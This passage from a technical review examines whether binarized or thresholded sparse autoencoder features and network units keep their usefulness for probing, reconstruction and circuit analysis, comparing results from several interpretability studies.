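The full set of thresholded features can also become less informative as texts get longer. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, of which 100 are active on each token. If all features were equally common and tokens were independent, 46% of the features would be active at least once in a text of 100 tokens. With 408 active features per token, as in one dictionary that Kantamneni and colleagues used, 92% would be. The true figures are lower because tokens in the same text tend to share features, but a dictionary with many active features per token could still produce mostly ones.

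If Kantamneni and colleagues used the same ranking of features, based on continuous activations, for the thresholded probe, that ranking may have favoured the continuous probe. Gallifant and colleagues also suspect that feature selection contributes to the disagreement, and leave the question to future work.

### Ties lower AUC without changing F1

Part of the loss that Kantamneni and colleagues saw could come from their choice of metric. Suppose a probe uses a single feature, and a test set contains 100 positive and 100 negative texts:

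| Feature | Positive texts | Negative texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 40 | 0 |
| Weakly active | 40 | 10 |
| Off | 20 | 90 |

The best rule here labels every text with an active feature positive. It classifies 170 of the 200 texts correctly, with an F1 of 0.84. Both a continuous and a binary probe can use this rule, so thresholding does not reduce accuracy or F1.

AUC also depends on the order of the texts within each group. The continuous probe ranks the 40 strongly active positives above the 10 weakly active negatives, while the binary probe gives them all the same score. Since ties count half, thresholding lowers the AUC from 0.87 to 0.85. A competing probe with an AUC of 0.86 would score below the continuous probe but above the binary one.

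A probe with 128 binary features can produce far more scores, so ties are less common. They could still matter if the L1 penalty leaves only a few nonzero weights. For example, a probe with ten nonzero weights can produce at most 1,024 different scores. Calculating F1 for the same probes would show whether ties matter, but Kantamneni and colleagues report only AUC.

### What weak activations contain

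Thresholding removes weak activations and makes the remaining ones equal. Removing weak activations could help if they are mostly noise. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report that many features are interpretable only when strongly active. For this reason, they trained dictionaries with binary activations.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives examples of features that respond to different things at different activation levels. One responds most strongly to texts about nuclear weapons, but at activations between 1.58 and 2.02 it responds to international conflict more generally. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but at lower activations it also responds to an aircraft carrier called Enterprise and to the word "shuttle" in texts unrelated to space.

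A threshold of 1 would count all these weak responses as full detections. A continuous probe can give them less influence, so it would do better on features like these at low thresholds, while the binary probe might do better at higher ones. The features come from different models, so their activation scale may not match Gemma Scope's. But they illustrate why a result at a single threshold is weak evidence about thresholding in general, and both 2025 studies describe results only for a threshold of 1.

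An experiment by Tillman and Mossing partly separates the effect of removing weak values from the effect of making strong values equal. They trained probes on the maximum of GPT-4o's feature activations over all tokens, then on the same features before the activation function had set small values to zero. The two versions performed about equally well, so removing weak values neither helped nor hurt much. This suggests that any loss from binarizing these features would come from making the strong values equal, which they didn't test. The experiment may also miss the effect of removing weak values, because a feature's maximum over hundreds of tokens will often be too high to be set to zero.

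### Predicting whether a language model will answer correctly

A probe can also predict a model's own behaviour, such as whether it will answer a question correctly. Gallifant and colleagues tested this on 9B-IT with factual questions, which came with a correct passage, a misleading passage or no passage. The model wrote free-form answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them as right or wrong. The researchers then trained logistic regression to predict the grade from thresholded features of the question and any passage.

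Macro F1 exceeded 0.80 with correct passages. Removing the passage or changing its contents lowered the score by around 20%. The thresholded features generally did better than raw activations, although an appendix describes them only as equal or better.

These results don't show whether thresholding helped. Gallifant and colleagues compare the full set of thresholded features with raw activations and with a small selection of features, but they don't report results for the full set with continuous values on this task.

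The probe also may not be detecting anything specific to 9B-IT. Features from the much smaller 2B model predicted 9B-IT's correctness nearly as well as 9B-IT's own features, and sometimes better. Gallifant and colleagues regard this as promising for using small models to monitor larger ones, but it may only mean that some questions are harder for both models and that the features indicate which ones. Several of the 2B features that mattered most have descriptions such as "array declarations" and "currency symbols", which have no obvious connection to factual knowledge. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they could be wrong.

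Predicting whether the model's answer will be right doesn't make the probe faithful to the model, because the probe doesn't predict what the answer will be. If two models gave different wrong answers to the same questions, those questions would have the same labels for both models.

Tillman and Mossing used continuous features to predict whether GPT-4o's answers were correct. They sampled five answers to each question from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o, and kept only questions on which all five were right or all five were wrong. This filter probably makes the task easier, because it removes the questions GPT-4o answers least consistently. With enough training data, every type of probe clearly outperformed asking GPT-4o whether its answer was correct. Thresholding the features in this experiment would provide the missing comparison, though on a different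 model.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies a simpler kind of failure, in which GPT-2 small fails to name the right person when completing a sentence about one person giving something to another. A logistic probe on a single sparse autoencoder feature predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.933 for all 24,576 features and 0.929 for the raw activations. The paper attributes the probes' success to information about particular words that is already present in the raw activations. It doesn't report results for thresholded features, but the single-feature probe would be an easy place to start testing them. If the feature predicts failure only by whether it is active, thresholding it at zero should leave the AUC almost unchanged.

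### What later tests add

Most of the other evidence comes from the same researchers or from experiments that changed more than the thresholding. Gallifant and colleagues also tried their method on PaliGemma 2, a version of Gemma that accepts images as well as text. The full set of thresholded features did best overall at classifying everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes. This is mildly surprising, because the tasks have between 20 and 102 classes, and activation strengths are usually more useful for finer distinctions. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

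In contrast, *SAE-Audit* (2026) suggests that thresholding hurts. It predicts clinical trial outcomes with two probes on language model features. One uses yes/no indicators of concepts that have passed a check on their meaning, and the other is a fully trained probe intended only for prediction. The yes/no probe scored 1.9 to 10.1 points lower on five measures, but the check also removes features, so the loss can't be attributed to binarization alone.

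Asghari and colleagues binarized sparse layers with no median loss in classification performance. This result is weak evidence about sparse autoencoders, because their networks had been trained with binary units, whereas Gemma Scope's autoencoders were trained with continuous activations.

The effect of thresholding may also depend on the particular dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries on the same language models with different random seeds and found that between 44% and 68% of a dictionary's features had a close counterpart in another dictionary. Neither 2025 study repeated its comparison on dictionaries trained with other seeds.

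None of this work settles the disagreement. Researchers could do so by running both designs on the same texts and dictionaries, with sums and maxima, full and selected feature sets, and several thresholds. Reporting accuracy, F1 and AUC for each pair of probes would show whether the choice of metric matters. Changing only sums to maxima would test whether text length explains the disagreement, and changing only the full set to 128 features would test whether redundancy does.

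## Do networks and feature dictionaries still work when their units can only be on or off?

An ordinary trained network can fail badly if all its units are made binary after training, but a network trained to have binary units can come close to normal accuracy. Feature dictionaries for language models also work with binary features, though they tend to reconstruct the model's activations less accurately.

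These results come from replacing the activations inside a running network with on/off patterns to see what the network's own later layers can do with them. This is a stronger test than a linear probe, which shows what a linear rule can extract from such a pattern.

Suppose a network distinguishes cats from dogs, which are equally common. Unit A's value is 1 for cats and 3 for dogs. Unit B's value is 0 for cats and 1 for dogs, but the next layer gives B no weight. It outputs "dog" when A exceeds 2 and "cat" otherwise. A researcher then thresholds both units at zero. A is on for every image, so the researcher sets it to its average value of 2. A probe on the binary pattern is still 100% accurate because it can use B, but the network now always outputs "cat", so its accuracy falls to 50%.

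If the researcher then retrains the next layer, it can learn to use B, and accuracy returns to 100%. Retraining therefore weakens the test, because the retrained layers can use information that the original network ignored.

Without retraining, on the other hand, a network may fail only because the new values are on the wrong scale, as the earlier probe did when its input shrank from 10 to 1. Setting each active unit to its usual "on" value is a fairer test.

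### Ordinary networks and networks trained to be binary

Retraining makes a large difference in *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*. With continuous ReLU units, its CIFAR-10 network classified 75.40% of images correctly. The binary versions had these accuracies:

| Network and binary layers | No retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, last layer | 38.04% | 62.39% |
| Ordinary network, all layers | 18.15% | 45.48% |
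| Trained to be binary, last layer | 75.76% | – |
| Trained to be binary, all layers | 72.14% | 73.08% |

Thresholding the ordinary network's last layer lowered its score by 37 points, and retraining the classifier above it recovered 24 of them. That classifier is linear, so retraining it is equivalent to fitting a linear probe to the on/off pattern. Most of the loss evidently came from a mismatch between the on/off pattern and the old classifier, and the remaining 13 points came from information that a linear rule could no longer use.

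The mismatch was much smaller on ImageNet. Thresholding the last hidden layer lowered accuracy from 56.66% to 53.67%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 54.06%, so the original classifier could use the on/off pattern almost as well as a new one. But thresholding all layers at once lowered accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level for a thousand classes.

To train networks for binary units, the researchers replaced ReLU with

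f(y) = min(max(k·y + 0.5, 0), 1)

where y is the pre-activation and k is a slope that the network learns. The function rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and stays flat on either side. The training objective rewards large values of k, which make the rise so steep that a step function can replace it after training.

With every layer binary, the CIFAR-10 network was only 3.3 points less accurate than the ordinary one, or 2.3 points after the classifier was retrained. Doubling the number of channels per layer raised accuracy to 76.22%, slightly above the ordinary network. The doubled network reached 78.05% before its activations were fully binary, so extra width made up for losing activation strengths, but those strengths still improved accuracy at the larger size.

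### One binary layer in an image network

To test the intuition that one bit per neuron is nearly enough, the researchers behind *SHADE* took four trained CIFAR-10 networks and replaced ReLU in one layer with

g(y) = m if y ≥ m, and 0 otherwise

where m is the average of the positive pre-activations. Because m is also the threshold, weakly active units count as off. The researchers then fine-tuned the layers above the binary one, so that they could adapt to the new values.

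| Network | Original | Late layer binary | Middle layer binary | First layer binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.68% | 64.92% | 62.45% | 61.13% |
| AlexNet-like | 83.25% | 82.71% | 82.38% | 82.01% |
| Inception | 91.34% | 91.41% | 90.88% | 90.21% |
| ResNet | 93.24% | 92.67% | 92.09% | 91.99% |

Most losses are about one point or less, but the fully connected network loses 3.6 points when its first layer is binary. The two small gains could easily be due to chance, since the test set has 10,000 images.

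In all four networks, the loss is largest in the first layer, even though more layers above it can adapt. Agrawal and colleagues used linear classifiers and also found the largest loss in AlexNet's first layer. Early layers may depend more on how strongly units activate because they measure graded properties such as contrast.

The results are weaker evidence about what the original networks used. When the first layer is binary, fine-tuning retrains almost the whole network. ResNet's 91.99% therefore shows that a network can learn to classify images from binary first-layer features, but the original ResNet may still have relied on how strongly those features were active. *SHADE* also has no control in which ReLU networks receive the same extra training. If that training alone would have raised their accuracy, the table understates how much binarizing lowers accuracy.

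In the AlexNet-like network, only the classification layer lies above the late binary layer, so fine-tuning there is close to fitting a linear probe. The loss of 0.54 points is therefore close to an encoding gap.

### Every node of a language model's circuit

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran a more demanding test by making all the units needed for a task binary at once. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so each unit had few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

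They then isolated the part of a model that performs each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They removed as many nodes (neurons and other single activations) as they could while keeping the task loss at 0.15, replacing each removed node's activation with its average. The remaining nodes form a circuit. If the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct one of two completions, 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Guessing would give a loss of 0.69.

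Gao and colleagues binarized a circuit by inserting a step function at every node:

ψ(x) = ℓ if x < (ℓ + r)/2, and r otherwise

The levels ℓ and r can be any two numbers, and the researchers choose their starting values separately for each node:

1. Try thresholds one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the node's lowest to its highest activation.
2. For each threshold, set ℓ to the average activation below it and r to the average above it.
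3. Keep the pair that harms performance least.

The final threshold is midway between the two levels, so it can differ from the trial threshold that produced them. If a node's activations are 0, 0, 0, 3 and 10, a trial threshold of 2.5 gives levels of 0 and 6.5. The final threshold is then 3.25, so the activation of 3 counts as low.

Freely chosen levels ℓ and r suit nodes whose negative values are meaningful. In the circuit for closing strings, for example, one neuron is positive when a double quotation mark opens the string and negative when a single one does. Setting negative values to 0 would make the single quotation mark look like no signal, whereas ℓ and r can preserve both signs.

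The step function takes over gradually during training. At first, each node passes on its activation unchanged. An S-shaped curve then replaces the original values and becomes steeper until it is a step. The setting t controls this change and falls from 1 to 0 according to

t = (1 − p)⁵

where p is the fraction of training completed. Halfway through, t is already about 0.03, so the circuit has a long time to adapt to nearly binary nodes. As with *SHADE*, this adaptation weakens the test. Gao and colleagues don't specify whether the weights between nodes change during this training or only the levels.

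Gao and colleagues report that circuits for many tasks can be binarized, but the results are noisy and appear only as a chart of losses averaged over tasks. With a fixed number of nonzero weights, circuits from larger models tended to lose less when binarized. With a fixed model size, more nonzero weights also helped. This second result is surprising because those models have larger and less interpretable circuits. Larger circuits possibly do better because they can spread a graded quantity over several binary nodes, as in the population codes discussed earlier. Gao and colleagues don't discuss how ordinary, dense transformers compare, so the experiment is weak evidence that sparse weights make activations more binary.

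### Nodes that need more than two values

Some nodes were hard to binarize even though their meaning was clear. One node in the bracket-closing task has three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Other nodes have values that increase steadily through the text, which help the model attend more to recent tokens. A single threshold would reduce this gradual preference to two groups, older and newer tokens.

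The bracket circuit also shows how a model can use the strength of an activation. One attention head, a component that combines information from earlier tokens, averages a signal for opening brackets over all tokens so far. If this average exceeds a threshold, a later head makes the model close two brackets instead of one.

Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1 and every other token 0. In ten tokens, one bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates the two cases. But if the nested list, which has two brackets, grows to 20 tokens without further brackets, its average falls to 2/20 = 0.1, and the model closes only one bracket.

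Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model, before removing any nodes. The model failed on long nested lists, and its failures tracked the fall in activation. Ordinary dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite error: the model closed two brackets on a simple list. The researchers predicted these errors from the circuit, which is good evidence that the model uses the strength of the activation.

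A circuit can combine graded and on/off nodes. For example, the depth of a list is graded, while the signal to close two brackets is nearly binary. If applying a step function at every node raises the loss, the cause may be just one or two nodes whose activation strength matters.

Gao and colleagues also describe a test that requires no retraining. If it matters only whether a node is on or off, then when the node is on, replacing its activation with any other "on" value it takes in real text should not change the model's performance. This test is similar to the shuffling control proposed earlier for probes, but it measures the model's own output. Based on the binarization results, they think their circuits would pass for some tasks but not in general.

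### Language models with binary feature dictionaries

A feature dictionary can be tested in a similar way, by replacing some of a language model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. Quirke and colleagues did this with dictionaries trained with features that are always 0 or 1, rather than ordinary dictionaries thresholded afterwards. Their activation function keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets every positive value among them to 1. This step function is flat except at its threshold, so its slope can't be used to update the weights during training. The researchers use the slope of a sigmoid instead.

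The experiments used both binary sparse autoencoders and binary transcoders. A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a model component's output from that component's input instead of reconstructing the input. The language models were SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B.

Binary features increased the reconstruction error. When the researchers inserted the reconstructions into SmolLM2-135M, binary features also harmed next-token prediction more than continuous ones did. This is expected, because a continuous dictionary can add half or twice a feature's direction to a reconstruction, while a binary dictionary needs additional features to express different amounts.

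Most of the experiments used transcoders with a skip connection, which adds a linear function of the continuous input to the output. Information about strength can bypass the binary features through this connection, so the harm to the language model could be larger without it.

Binary features were easier to interpret on average. Quirke and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from texts that activated it, then use the description to judge which other texts or tokens would activate it. They scored these judgements with F1. In SmolLM2-135M, binary transcoders matched or beat continuous ones in every layer on the token judgements.

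The advantage disappeared when common features counted for more. The most frequent binary feature in one layer was on for over half of all tokens, while no continuous feature exceeded 10%. To see how this changes the average, suppose nine features score 0.9 and are each active on 1% of tokens, while another scores 0.5 and is active on 50%. The plain average is 0.86, but weighting by frequency lowers it to

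(9 · 1 · 0.9 + 50 · 0.5) / (9 · 1 + 50) = 0.56

With this kind of weighting, continuous features scored slightly better overall. Quirke and colleagues suggest that binarization pushes the information normally stored in weak activations into uninterpretable features that activate very often. They conclude that features with mixed meanings may be unavoidable, and they don't recommend binary dictionaries for most purposes.

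A simpler explanation for the frequent features is that they can carry more information. A binary feature that is on for 1% of tokens carries at most 0.08 bits per token, while one that is on for half of them can carry a full bit. Training for accurate reconstruction may therefore favour frequent features when activation strengths are unavailable.

The result also varies between models. In SmolLM2-1.7B, binary transcoders scored better even with frequency weighting, at 0.801 against 0.658 for tokens and 0.702 against 0.670 for texts. This was a single training run, and the researchers used a different optimizer for the larger model, so model size may not explain the difference.

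High scores can also be misleading. One binary feature for words related to searching had perfect scores, but it was off for several occurrences of "search" in the same texts. The scoring compared texts where the feature was active with random texts where it was inactive, and the random texts rarely contained such words.

### Better for some probes, worse for the model

Quirke and colleagues also trained classifiers on small numbers of dictionary features in SmolLM2-135M. The following scores are averages over three random seeds. For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers trained the dictionaries further to keep the language model's output closer to the original.

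| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

The paper's text says that binary features did worse before fine-tuning, but its table shows them ahead in three of the four layers and clearly worse in layer 0.

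The binary and continuous features come from separately trained dictionaries, so these differences aren't encoding gaps. They do show that a representation can be better for probing but worse for the language model. A classifier needs only the information relevant to its label, while the language model needs whatever helps it predict the next token.

A feature's interpretability is also a poor predictor of how much the model uses it. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder by interpretability score, divided them into groups with roughly equal total activity, and switched off one group at a time. The effect on the language model's loss was about the same for all but two groups, both of which had very high scores.

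### A different way to train binary features

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that binary features caused no significant difference in reconstruction loss. They abbreviate "Binary Autoencoder" as BAE, which Quirke and colleagues also use for the previous method, the "binary sparse autoencoder".

The Binary Autoencoder turns on every unit whose pre-activation is at least zero, without limiting how many are on for a given token. Instead, training penalises how often units are on across a batch of 512 activation vectors. If unit i is on for a share pᵢ of the batch, the penalty is proportional to

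−p₁ log₂ p₁ − p₂ log₂ p₂ − …

A unit that is on for half the batch adds 0.5 to this sum, while one that is on for 1% adds only 0.07. Another penalty discourages units from turning on and off together. In contrast, keeping only the k strongest features on each token does not stop the same features from being active on most tokens.

| | Binary sparse autoencoders and transcoders | Binary Autoencoder |
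|---|---|---|
| Source | Quirke and colleagues | Cho and colleagues |
| Language models | SmolLM2, 135M and 1.7B | Llama 3.2, 1B and 3B |
| Active features | k strongest on each token | All at or above zero, with penalties across a batch |
| Very frequent features | More than with continuous features | Fewer than with continuous features |
| Reported reconstruction loss | Higher than with continuous features | Not significantly different |
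| Reconstructions inserted into the language model | Yes | No |

The very frequent features that Quirke and colleagues found may therefore come from their training method rather than from binarization itself. This doesn't show that the Binary Autoencoder avoids losing information.

Cho and colleagues don't report a statistical test for the claim about reconstruction, and there is little support for it in their results. In all five layers they examined, the Binary Autoencoder's loss was 25% to 100% higher than a continuous TopK autoencoder's. In one layer, an ordinary ReLU autoencoder had a loss of 0.00003, compared with 0.04 for the binary one. A loss that low may mean the ReLU autoencoder was hardly sparse, so TopK is probably the fairer comparison.

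In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues compressed activations into binary codes, then reconstructed the activations from those codes. The cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed vectors was 0.68 to 0.86. They acknowledge that the reconstructions are distorted.

Giving each feature more than two strengths reduced the error. Cho and colleagues combined several binary units into one number before reconstruction, so that two bits give the strengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They kept the number of feature directions the same in one layer of Llama 3.2-1B:

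| Bits per feature | Possible strengths | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0110 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0070 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0066 |

The second bit lowered the loss by 30%, and the third and fourth together lowered it by another 10% of its original value. Coarse information about strength was evidently enough for most of the improvement.

Cho and colleagues used their features to influence the language model's behaviour. They built a vector from the features that best distinguished prompts with worked examples from prompts without them. Adding this vector to the model's activations improved its answers to prompts without examples more than vectors from other dictionaries did. This shows that the learned directions affect the model. It doesn't test whether the model can work with binary reconstructions, because the vector was added to the original activations and didn't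 replace them.

### Why sparse layers may lose less

Binarization may matter less when few units are active. Asghari and colleagues found that it lowered classification accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points for wide ReLU layers but caused no measurable loss for sparse layers. They suggest that sparse layers already carry their information in which units are active.

A simple calculation supports this. If pre-activations follow a normal distribution, the angle between a layer's continuous activations and its on/off pattern depends on how many units stay active:

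| Active units | Typical angle |
|---|---|
| All positive ones, as with ReLU | 37° |
| Largest 10% | 13° |
| Largest 1% | 7° |

The angle shrinks because the largest values are relatively similar. With ReLU, active values range from almost zero upwards, and binarization makes the weakest count as much as the strongest. The largest 10% are all at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean and average about 1.75, so setting them to the same value changes much less. Real pre-activations may not be normally distributed, so the exact angles will vary.

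Asghari and colleagues found that binary sparse layers were 0.50 to 0.62 points more accurate than binary ReLU layers when the layers were at least 16 times as wide as the input. They attribute this lead to the accuracy that ReLU layers lose when binarized. That explains the lead at 128 and 256 times the input width, but they detected no such loss at 16 and 64 times. Part of the lead might come from tuning, because they used validation data to choose the number of active units in each sparse network, and ReLU layers have no equivalent setting.

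A binary layer can work well without being sparse. In *Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers*, an ImageNet network trained to have a binary last hidden layer had 42% of that layer's units on, and its accuracy was 56.13%, compared with 56.66% for the ordinary network.

Binarization made even sparse layers less accurate on Asghari and colleagues' regression tasks. Reconstructing a language model's activations is also a regression task, since every entry of the activation vector is a continuous target. This may be why Quirke and colleagues' very sparse dictionaries reconstructed activations less accurately with binary features, even though those features were often better for classification.
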